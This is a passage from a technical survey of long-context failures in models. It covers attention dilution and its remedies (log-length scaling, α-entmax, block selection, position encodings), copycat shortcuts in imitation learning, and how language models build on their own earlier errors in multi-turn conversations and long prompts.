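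The comparison model was a dense retriever trained from the same language model. It turns the query and the documents into one vector each and picks the document whose vector is closest to the query's.

| Documents | Attention model correct | Dense retriever correct | Right document's share of the attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0.74 |
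| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.01 |

The last column compares the size of the right document's contribution with the size of the whole attention output at layer 19 of 28, where the model begins to settle on a code.

The dense retriever has no dilution, since its match between a query and a document does not depend on the number of other documents. Its accuracy still fell because the larger collections contain more documents that resemble the right one. Gollapudi and colleagues chose up to 24 similar but wrong documents for each query. The largest collection contains all of them, while the smallest contains only about one for every four queries. The attention model's fall from 95.8% to 0.2% therefore includes the effect of these similar documents as well as dilution. The gap between the two systems is a better measure of the harm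 from dilution, and it grows from nothing at 1,000 documents to 20 points at 10,000.

The dilution formula also explains only part of the fall in attention weight inside the model. In the six heads of layer 19 that did most of the retrieval, the weight on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.002 when the number of documents increased 20-fold. If the scores had stayed the same, it would have fallen only to about 0.2. The rest of the fall came from a drop in the right document's scores relative to the others.

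The model encodes each document separately, so the document's key vectors hardly changed with the size of the collection. The query's vector must therefore have matched them less well. Earlier layers build that vector by reading from all the documents, so dilution in those layers probably reduced Δ in the later ones. If so, the formula with a fixed Δ understates the problem for a deep model.

### From a small weight to a wrong prediction

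A small weight doesn't always make the output wrong. The output is a weighted average of value vectors, and the irrelevant ones may largely cancel. If they point in random directions and have the same length as the relevant one, the sum of L − 1 of them grows only as √(L − 1). The ratio of signal to noise is then

e^Δ / √(L − 1)

With Δ = 5, this ratio is 15 at L = 100 and still 1.5 at L = 10,000, although the weight has dropped to 0.015. Later layers could amplify the signal, and the gap Δ would then need to grow with L only half as fast as the weight formula suggests.

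Irrelevant values do not cancel out when they have something in common. In the million-token test, the attention output at layer 19 shrank by only 36% as the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000, and content from the wrong documents replaced content from the right one. The median cosine similarity between outputs for different queries also rose from 0.47 to 0.90, evidently because the wrong documents were adding up to a shared average.

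Veličković and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which one item has a high value and all the others have the same lower value. With enough items, the model gives the same output whether or not the set includes the high item, so it must get one of the two sets wrong. The proof relies on the high item's weight falling below the precision of the arithmetic, which would take over two billion items with 32-bit numbers and Gemma's average spread. Failures at practical lengths must therefore come from the difficulty of reading a small signal among others, which depends on the values and the later layers.

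Excess weight can also go to a neutral position. Many transformers learn to put much of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the sink's position to the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones. Every later token can attend to the first, while the first token's vector takes in nothing from the others. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), sinks are useful because they stop deep models from mixing the tokens' vectors too much.

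A sink helps when the window holds nothing relevant to a head. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the model's calculation, which is better than adding an average of irrelevant items. But a sink reduces the weights of all other items by the same factor, so it doesn't improve the ratio of relevant to irrelevant weight. A version of Gollapudi and colleagues' model trained with an added sink was right on only 2.5% of queries with 10,000 documents. Sinks may also not be fully neutral, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the first token carries general information that affects the output.

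Several heads and layers could sharpen a weak signal. Residual connections in transformers add each token's earlier vector to the output of every layer. Veličković and colleagues point out that differences between tokens can therefore survive a layer whose attention has spread out, and that a later layer can enlarge them again. But the relevant information reaches the position where the model makes its prediction only if some head gives the right item enough weight.

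In the million-token test, some heads still ranked the right document first when the sum of all the heads' scores did not. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the summed scores did so for only 6%. With 10,000 documents, the figures were 8% and 0%. To use the correct rankings, the later layers would have needed some way to identify which head had produced them.

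Finally, training can enlarge Δ. A gap of 9.6 gives the relevant item a weight of 0.60 in a window of 10,000, and some of Gemma's heads have a spread well above that. When their training windows were long enough, Fathi's music models learned to copy from around 300 tokens earlier. A long window therefore need not cause dilution if the model trained on inputs of similar length, with enough examples of distant items that matter.

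When training inputs are short, widening the gap soon stops reducing the training loss by much. With 16 items, a gap of 5 already gives the relevant one 91% of the weight. A wider gap also requires larger values in the weight matrices or vectors, which Veličković and colleagues associate with overfitting. Changing the training method can move attention towards useful text even at a fixed length. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning left 13.5% of attention on the content of the input, compared with 41.4% under its own method.

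Letting a language model write out its reasoning before answering is a less reliable solution. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that attending to this extra text can't help much unless the model gave the relevant item substantial weight while writing some part of it.

### Many weak competitors or a few strong ones

The formula so far assumes that all irrelevant items have the same low score. If m irrelevant items (distractors) score only Δ′ below the relevant item, the relevant item's weight is at most 1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ′)), however short the window is. In the example with Δ = 5, a single distractor with the same score as the relevant item takes as much weight as 148 ordinary irrelevant items. Ten such distractors in a window of 100 reduce the relevant item's weight from 0.60 to 0.09.

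A longer window contains more weak distractors and is also more likely to contain a strong one by chance. If irrelevant scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the highest averages about 2.5 among 100 items and 3.9 among 10,000. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats this rising maximum and the growing total weight of irrelevant items as separate causes of failure. Sharpening the attention weights helps when many weak items compete with the relevant one, but makes things worse when a distractor has the highest score.

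Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared the effects of length and competing statements in five small language models. Each text contained one statement giving a secret code for something, such as the river, and ended with a question about that code. With neutral filler (random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. With filler made of similar statements about 51 different things, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

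The result with neutral filler is compatible with the dilution formula. Liu found that this model's loss stayed near zero until the weight on the evidence fell to about 0.35. In a window of 32,000, the weight stays at that level if the evidence scores about 9.8 higher than the filler, and the gap may well be that large when the filler is neutral text.

Most of the harm came from statements that gave a different code for the thing in question. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss rose by 0.02 (in natural-log units) when there was no such contradiction and by 2.24 when there was at least one. But this is not all due to attention. Apart perhaps from its position, nothing marks the original statement as the correct one, so an ideal predictor facing two contradictory codes would have to give each a probability of about one half. That alone costs 0.69, about half of the 1.37 that Liu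 measured with a single contradiction at 2,048 tokens. (The short text used for comparison contained only the right statement, so its author had already removed the ambiguity.)

Liu also found that the weight on the evidence explained 58% of the variation in this model's loss, while the logarithm of length explained 5%. Contradictions probably account for much of this relationship, because they draw weight away from the evidence and also make the answer ambiguous. Among texts without contradictions, the weight explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in loss, depending on which of the five models was tested. Liu did not change the weights directly, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss they caused.

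### Scaling the scores with length

Since the required gap grows with log L, an obvious remedy is to multiply all the scores by s·log L, where s is a constant that can be learned. The relevant item's weight then becomes approximately

1 / (1 + L^(1 − sΔ))

which no longer falls towards zero if sΔ is at least 1. In the earlier example, suppose the multiplier is 1 at L = 100. It is then 2 at L = 10,000, so the gap of 5 becomes 10 and the weight is 0.69 where it would otherwise be 0.015. The extra computation is negligible.

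Mohsenvand tested this rule on the card game SET. The task was to decide whether any two cards on the table form a valid set of three with a given card. The attention layer scored every pair of table cards, giving 28 candidates for 8 cards and about 66,000 for 364. Mohsenvand first set the layer's weights by hand, so that poor learning could not affect the result. With a fixed temperature tuned for 8 cards, errors began at 48 cards. With one tuned for 32 cards, they began at 256. When the temperature fell in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates, every answer was right up to 364 cards, the largest size tested.

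Layers that had learned the game from tables of 8 cards were right on 72.0% of deals with 364 cards. Multiplying their scores by 2, 4 and 8, without retraining, raised their accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. The layers had therefore learned good scores, and dilution caused nearly all their errors. A layer that compares pairs through a third item also needs computation that grows with the cube of the number of items.

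Scaling can't correct bad scores, as the 36.3% accuracy in the priority task showed. Veličković and colleagues tried a milder form of scaling on the same task, lowering the temperature only when the weights were spread across many items. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384.

Yang and colleagues add a bonus to the attention scores of the controlling prefix alone, and the bonus grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Adding it improved control over long outputs for six prefix methods without retraining. This is good evidence that dilution caused some of the loss of control, but the method works only when the user knows in advance which tokens matter.

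### Sparse weights and decay

Another remedy is to replace softmax with a function that can give irrelevant items a weight of exactly zero. The function α-entmax computes

wᵢ = [(α − 1)·sᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

where the brackets turn negative numbers into zero and the threshold τ makes the weights sum to one. Softmax is the limit as α approaches 1. Take α = 2 and a window with one score of 2, one of 1.5 and a thousand of 0.5. The threshold is 1.25, so the first two items get weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and the others get nothing, however many there are. Softmax would give the first item less than 0.5%.

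Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained language models with 420 million parameters on 2,048-token windows and tested them on finding a hidden item in longer texts. At 16,000 tokens, the softmax model succeeded in 0.8% of cases and the model with α-entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, in 1.2%. Softmax with scaled scores reached 75.2%, and α-entmax with learned scaling reached 97.4%. Exact zeros therefore helped little here without scaling. On a harder version with 8,000 tokens, the best of the four models succeeded in only 25.4% of cases.

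With a fixed temperature, the threshold can also exclude relevant items, because the range of scores tends to widen as the window grows and fewer items stay above the threshold. In a test of recalling stored pairs at 256 times the training length, α-entmax scored 66.8% with a fixed temperature and 99.0% with learned scaling, while softmax scored 80.2%. Scaled α-entmax also did better than softmax on ordinary text. When Vasylenko and colleagues lengthened medical articles from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, perplexity rose from 15.31 to 18.23 with softmax but only from 12.61 to 12.90 with scaled α-entmax.

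A model can also reduce the scores of old items, which protects recent information but loses distant information, as a forget gate does. ALiBi, a widely used method, subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each step of distance. If that amount is 0.01, all the irrelevant items in an infinitely long window together count for about as much as 100 irrelevant items with no subtraction. A recent item with Δ = 5 then keeps a weight of about 0.60 however long the input grows. An equally relevant item 1,000 steps back loses 10 from its score and gets a weight below 0.0001.

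Other designs learn the rate of decay from the input. Stick-breaking attention, for example, can reduce scores quickly in one passage and slowly in another. Vasylenko and colleagues used ALiBi in half the heads and no distance penalty in the rest, so that some heads could still find distant items. This worked better than the other position methods they tried, with both softmax and α-entmax.

### Choosing blocks before attending

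A model can also divide its window into blocks, choose the most promising ones and attend only to those. Gollapudi and colleagues used the attention scores from layer 16 to select 256 documents for the later layers. The table gives the percentage of queries answered correctly with this method and with the other remedies, on the largest collections from three datasets.

| Method | MS MARCO, 10,000 documents | HotpotQA, 10,000 documents | Natural Questions, 8,607 documents |
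|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Added sink | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Scores scaled by log of collection size | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| 256 documents selected first | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Scaling and selection | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Dense retriever | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

Selection brought the attention model's accuracy close to the dense retriever's. Each figure comes from 400 queries, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Scaling recovered much of the accuracy on MS MARCO even though the weight on the right document in layer 19 rose only from 0.002 to 0.019. A weight of 2% can evidently be enough for some correct answers. The attention model also needs roughly a thousand times as much memory to store the documents as the dense retriever does.

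A model that attends only to selected blocks cannot use the evidence if the block containing it is not selected. In the MS MARCO test, the right document was among the 256 selected for 96% of queries, but other selectors are less reliable. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs that attend to a fixed number of blocks, Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and HiLS. Both were trained on windows of about 8,000 tokens with the same position encoding. The spread of their attention, measured by its entropy, changed little in longer texts. Yet NSA found a hidden item in 89% of cases at 8,000 tokens and only 25% at 32,000, while HiLS still found it in 99% at 512,000. As texts grew longer, NSA more often ranked a wrong block above the one containing the evidence.

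Dilution can also return when a model averages the softmax weights of several heads before choosing blocks, according to *DashAttention* (2026). DashAttention avoids that step by using a form of α-entmax and choosing a variable number of blocks. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, however, its entropy changed more than that of NSA or HiLS as the text got longer, and it found the hidden item in only 13% of cases at 32,000 tokens.

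### Distances that did not occur in training

Attention scores alone do not depend on the order of the items, so most transformers add a position encoding. If the encoding produces misleading scores at distances not covered in training, a model can fail on longer inputs even when there is little competition for weight.

RoPE, the most common position encoding, rotates parts of the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions, so the attention score depends on the distance between those positions. Some parts rotate quickly and others very slowly. Suppose one slow part turns by only 90 degrees over the whole training window. At twice that distance it turns by 180 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training, and a contribution that was positive at short range becomes negative.

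Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary attention model with RoPE on windows of about 8,000 tokens. The model found a hidden item in 100% of cases at that length and in none at 16,000. Dilution can't plausibly explain this sudden failure, since doubling the window would only lower a weight of 0.60 to 0.43. Without retraining the model, they then applied YaRN, which slows the rotations to keep the angles closer to the familiar range. Accuracy rose to 99% at 16,000 tokens but was 44% at 128,000. YaRN also sharpens the attention weights, so this test does not completely separate the effect of dilution from that of unfamiliar angles.

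A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The same kind of model scored 99% at 16,000 tokens without any adjustment when it used HoPE, an encoding that leaves out the slow rotations. Its accuracy fell to 75% at 32,000 tokens and 0% at 128,000, while its attention spread out steadily. Removing the unfamiliar angles delayed the failure but did not prevent dilution. Scaling the queries with the logarithm of length halved the change in attention entropy and restored part of the accuracy.

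Removing the position encoding may not solve the problem, because a model can still infer positions from the rule that each token attends only to earlier ones. Hu and colleagues tracked a HiLS model without position encoding during training. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, its average retrieval score rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000. Over the same period, a token's absolute position became easier to read from the model's internal vectors. This suggests that the model had learned to rely on position patterns specific to its training length, though the evidence is only a correlation.

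To separate the effect of distance from competition for attention, Liu hid the neutral filler from Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention but kept the position numbers as if the filler were still there. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points, but it did not fall when the same filler was visible. Hidden filler can't take attention weight from relevant tokens, so the long gap in positions must have caused the drop.

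## Past actions and past errors in the input: shortcuts that fail in use

When a model is in use, its input history often reflects its own earlier outputs. A self-driving car's camera frames reflect its recent braking, and a chatbot's input includes its previous replies. During training, the history usually reflects an expert's actions or contains text by other writers. The model can learn to rely on these in ways that fail once its own outputs replace them, even if it has plenty of data and a perfect memory.

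### A driver that never starts

Suppose a car records its expert driver's action, brake or throttle, at short intervals, and the driver repeats the previous action 95% of the time. A model that always copies the last action is right 95% of the time, including on recordings kept out of training. It is wrong only when the driver switches, and after each mistake the recording supplies the driver's real action for the next prediction. In use, the last action is the model's own. Once the car has stopped, the last action is "brake", so the model brakes again and the car never starts. (If the model picked its action at random with the predicted probabilities, the car would start after 20 steps on average, whether the light was red or green.)

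A single camera frame shows little about the last action, so a model with one frame has to use the traffic light and the cars ahead. If it is right 85% of the time and its probabilities are accurate, its loss is 0.61 bits. A second frame shows whether the car was moving, so the model can copy the last action and cut its loss to 0.29 bits. More frames make this shortcut easier to find. If each pair of successive frames indicates the action correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three pairs is right 90% of the time, as long as the action stays the same. Learning when to start is much harder, because only one step in 40 is a start.

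With enough recordings, a model could learn to combine the light with the last action. But more data does not stop the copying if the driver reacts to something the camera does not show. If the light is outside the picture, the best prediction from the recordings may be to repeat the last action, and even an ideal predictor of the driver's actions would then keep the car stopped. A longer history cannot make an ideal predictor less accurate as long as the histories come from the process it was built to predict, but when the model drives, the past actions are its own instead of the driver's. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes an extreme case in robot control, where copying an input reproduces part of the training target exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

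Unlike the irrelevant items in attention dilution, the last action is highly predictive in training, so the model learns to give it a large weight. Sharper attention could therefore make the copying worse.

### Evidence from imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy, a model that chooses actions, to predict what an expert did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies policies that rely on cues that accompany the expert's actions without causing them. In one example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is already on.

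They tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One policy received the previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a number drawn on the screen. The other received random noise instead, or the unaltered game image. Both used the same network design and demonstrations, and both predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In use, the policy with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the loss on held-out demonstrations and the score in play.

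De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Wang and colleagues compared two driving networks in a realistic video game. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's past positions.

| Input | Prediction error on recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

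The policy without history did better on all three driving measures, though the collision and intervention figures have wide margins of error. A developer who chose the window by its error on recordings would have picked the policy that drove worse.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether policies trained to imitate an expert copied their own past actions in six simulated robot tasks. The policies received joint positions but not speeds, so they needed at least two frames to estimate motion. Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, its errors were 3 to 38 times smaller for the imitator's actions than for the expert's. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement.

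The second frame still helped in five of the six tasks. In one, it raised the average reward from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. Copying probably reduced the benefit of history in these five tasks without eliminating it.

To discourage the policy from copying its previous action, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover that action from the policy's internal features, and penalised the policy when the network succeeded. The second network also received the next action, so the policy had no reason to discard information that the two actions share. On a one-legged hopping robot, this increased the error on recorded actions more than tenfold but raised the reward from 293 to 683. Also limiting how much information the features could carry raised the reward to 1,086. The method did not significantly improve performance when the input was camera images.

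A cruder remedy, randomly hiding past frames during training, did worse than ordinary training with history in five of the six tasks. DAgger was more effective. In this method, the policy acts, an expert gives the right action for the situations the policy reaches, and those answers are added to the training data. With 1,000 expert answers, the walking robot's reward rose from 592 to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. But DAgger needs an expert who can answer on demand. On a simulated humanoid, the reward was only 812 even after 500,000 answers, compared with 4,963 for the expert.

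### Longer histories in recent robot policies

Copying is less clearly the problem in newer robot policies. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on diffusion policies, which generate a series of actions by gradually removing noise. Older policies trained by regression showed the expected copying. The diffusion policies had the opposite fault. By this measure, their actions depended on previous actions 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did.

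Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policies to output their past actions as well as their future ones, which encourages them to retain information about those past actions. After this change, lengthening the history from 2 to 16 steps generally improved performance, especially on tasks that required memory. They also tested policies on four such tasks with real robots, including one that required transferring exactly two scoops. Policies without history succeeded in 15% of attempts on average. Policies given history but trained in the ordinary way almost always failed on three of the four tasks, while those trained to output past actions succeeded in 70% of attempts.

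It is less certain that predicting past actions caused the improvement. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies in simulation, with histories of up to 80 steps. Their ordinary policies already predicted past actions, yet some still failed with long histories. Torne and colleagues had also trained the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then frozen it, mainly to save computation. Agarwal and colleagues found that this freezing contributed to success, either alone or together with predicting past actions.

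They also found that simply lengthening the history often worked, given enough demonstrations and a suitable network. The transformer design that Torne and colleagues used failed on many tasks, but a network that attends to each past time step separately did much better. With this network, long histories still reduced success on some tasks when demonstrations were scarce, but the drop shrank as the researchers added data.

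One task required the robot to push a block to the centre of a table and then back to the side it came from. With few demonstrations, long-history policies often failed at the pushing. When they completed the movement, they usually returned the block to the correct side, so they had remembered where it started. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes small errors that take the robot into unfamiliar situations. They did not test directly for copying. Training on a mixture of short and long histories improved success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 over the best ordinary long-history policies when data was scarce, and matched the success of the best short-history policy.

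Other recent designs hide part of the history. *μVLA* (2026) keeps past actions out of a robot policy's memory, while *BPP* (2026) supplies only selected key frames. *BPP* notes that long histories contain other misleading patterns, so hiding past actions may not be enough. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, researchers have not shown that any fix designed for one form of causal confusion works on another.

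### Errors in a language model's own output

Language models have a similar problem with mistakes, because text that contains one error is more likely to contain another. Suppose 90% of writers get 1% of their sums wrong and the other 10% get 30% wrong. An ideal predictor of their text initially assigns a 3.9% probability to a sum being wrong. After one wrong sum, it assigns a 77% probability to the writer being in the careless 10%, and a 23% probability to the next sum being wrong. This inference is process identification, and it predicts the text well, but it makes the model less useful if the first error was the model's own and the user wants a correct answer.

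Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors in the history have this effect. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

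To separate the effect of errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model had updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Adding errors reduced it further. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 error-free turns, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

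Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every previous answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may also have made them less likely to continue the pattern in their input. Asking models to check their previous answers was less reliable. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made mistakes while checking.

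Gemma3 12B became more accurate as Sinha and colleagues shortened the window of past turns it could see. A short window suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. It would not help a model that had to remember an instruction from the first turn.

Such errors also seem to matter in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They estimated that the agents had built on or repeated their earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on a second and 48% on a third. These estimates depend on the researchers' judgement of what caused each failure.

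### Conversations over several turns

Users often explain what they want gradually, and a model may guess the missing details too early. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 instructions into reworded pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn to each of 15 models. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower than when the models received the original instruction all at once. When they received all the pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explained little of the drop.

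Scores fell mostly because the models became less consistent. For each instruction, a model's score in its best tenth of attempts fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed complete solutions before they had all the information, then relied on those solutions in later turns.

A further test of two models is better evidence that the earlier conversation lowered scores. At the end of each conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. Although the final message contained everything the model needed, the earlier conversation lowered its score by about 14 points.

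The performance of the two reasoning models in the main experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as that of the others. Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' result. In the addition task, every turn supplied the number to add, so the model never had to guess what the user wanted. With the split instructions, models could guess at the missing details, and the reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

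Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop comes from a mismatch between what the user means and what the model infers, not from a lack of ability. Earlier replies could still do harm, because a wrong guess about the user's meaning stays in the input. Splitting a task across turns also matters less when each turn is a separate job. Laban and Hayashi found no drop in translation, where new sentences added work without changing the earlier translations.

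Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The decline is not inevitable, however. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents, and at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

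*Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into the earlier turns and compared accuracy on each problem with and without them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.52 after two wrong answers, so doing well on a problem without the wrong answers did not guarantee doing well with them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73. These correlations do not measure how much accuracy fell.

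Performance also degrades in long programming conversations, but the cause is harder to identify. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) gave six models 542 tasks with requirements that changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. Each new requirement also made the task harder, so the models' earlier code may explain only part of the loss.

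### Training on conversations and cleaning the history

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the harm as an inequality:

p(correct | user's messages, model's replies) < p(correct | user's messages)

A longer history would not lower the average accuracy of an ideal predictor of correct answers, so training can reduce the harm. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used the same model as teacher and student. The teacher received the whole task in one message, while the student received it over several turns and learned to match the teacher's behaviour. After this training, the multi-turn performance of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

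Users can get part of the benefit without retraining the model. Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the model to gather all the requirements into one message, then starting a new conversation with that message. The user still has to check the message, because it can carry over a wrong assumption or omit a requirement.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations with shortened histories. In one example, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the model wrongly carried over a setting from its earlier code. Without the earlier reply, the new code was correct. Across the conversations, GPT-5 often judged answers to be as good or better when a one-sentence summary replaced each past reply. The summaries also led to shorter, more focused answers, which may explain some of the preference.

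Removing all past replies but keeping the user's messages reduced quality slightly in the main test, and removing the whole history reduced it considerably. About 36% of later requests needed no history, but others referred to something in a particular reply, such as a faulty citation. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to decide when to leave out past replies.

Past mistakes can also be useful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that had already recovered from one error. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, but some types of error may be easier to recover from.

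Deleting a failed step from the input can cause the agent to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small language models that made a faulty call to a software tool, received an error message and made the same call again. The failed call was still in the input, where the model could copy it. But deleting both the call and the message restores the input that produced the mistake, and a model that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat it. The paper recommends removing the text of the failed call but keeping the diagnosis.

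## Language models with long prompts: length, position and distractors

A prompt can also grow with text the model did not write, such as a contract, a set of search results or a folder of code. If the added text does not change the right answer, any loss of accuracy is learning error.

In practice, adding text changes several things at once. Suppose a user pastes a 300-page manual in front of a question that one paragraph answers. The prompt becomes longer, the paragraph may end up in the middle, and other paragraphs may resemble it. If the answer also depends on a table 100 pages later, the model has more reasoning to do. Experimenters can vary each of these separately:

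- Length: keep the question and the evidence, and add neutral filler.
- Position: keep the total length, and move the evidence.
- Distractors: replace neutral filler with passages that resemble the evidence.
- Reasoning: keep the text, and ask questions that need more steps.

The other effects are larger when a question requires more reasoning. If a model reads each fact correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads all ten facts needed for a harder question correctly 90% of the time. If a longer prompt lowers its accuracy on each fact to 95%, its accuracy on all ten falls to 60%. So a four-point drop on a simple search test can mean a 30-point drop on a task that combines ten facts.

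### Early tests

In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the worst positions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no documents. *FocuSFT* attributes the effect of position to position encodings and training data, which lead models to give more attention to the start and end of a prompt regardless of content.

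Distractors can reduce accuracy even in a short prompt. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems, and the models' accuracy dropped sharply. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) tested the effect of prompt length by padding true-or-false reasoning questions from about 250 tokens to 3,000. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%, where guessing would score 50%, even though the padded prompts were far shorter than the models' context windows. The result does not show whether the models failed to find the facts or found them and failed to reason with them.

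### Accuracy falls even when the model can recite the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these two failures. They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between them. They used four kinds of task:

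- Sums: the evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three.
- Word problems: the evidence is a school arithmetic problem with worked steps, from the GSM8K collection.
- Exam questions: the model chooses one of four options, from the MMLU collection.
- Coding: the model completes a short Python function, from the HumanEval collection.

In separate runs, the models had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 97% of the exam questions, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. With the filler, its accuracy in answering the same questions fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so it lost almost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. On the sums, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 68% to 2%, while its rate of exact copying fell by only one percentage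 point.

Du and colleagues report drops of 13.9 to 85 percentage points, although Llama's drop on word problems was slightly below this range, at 12.3 points with the most filler. The largest drop was on the sums, where Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. Its exact recital also fell, from 100% to 83%, so retrieval was imperfect, but misreading cannot explain most of the drop in accuracy. If independent misreadings caused all the errors, Llama would have read each of the three numbers correctly only 48% of the time, yet it could usually copy all 50 without a mistake.

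They then changed the filler to remove the distraction. In one version, they replaced the essays with spaces. In another, they masked the filler so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which stayed 30,000 positions apart. In a third, they put the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence and the question were next to each other. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

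| Model and task | Accuracy without filler (%) | Essays between | Spaces between | Hidden filler between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
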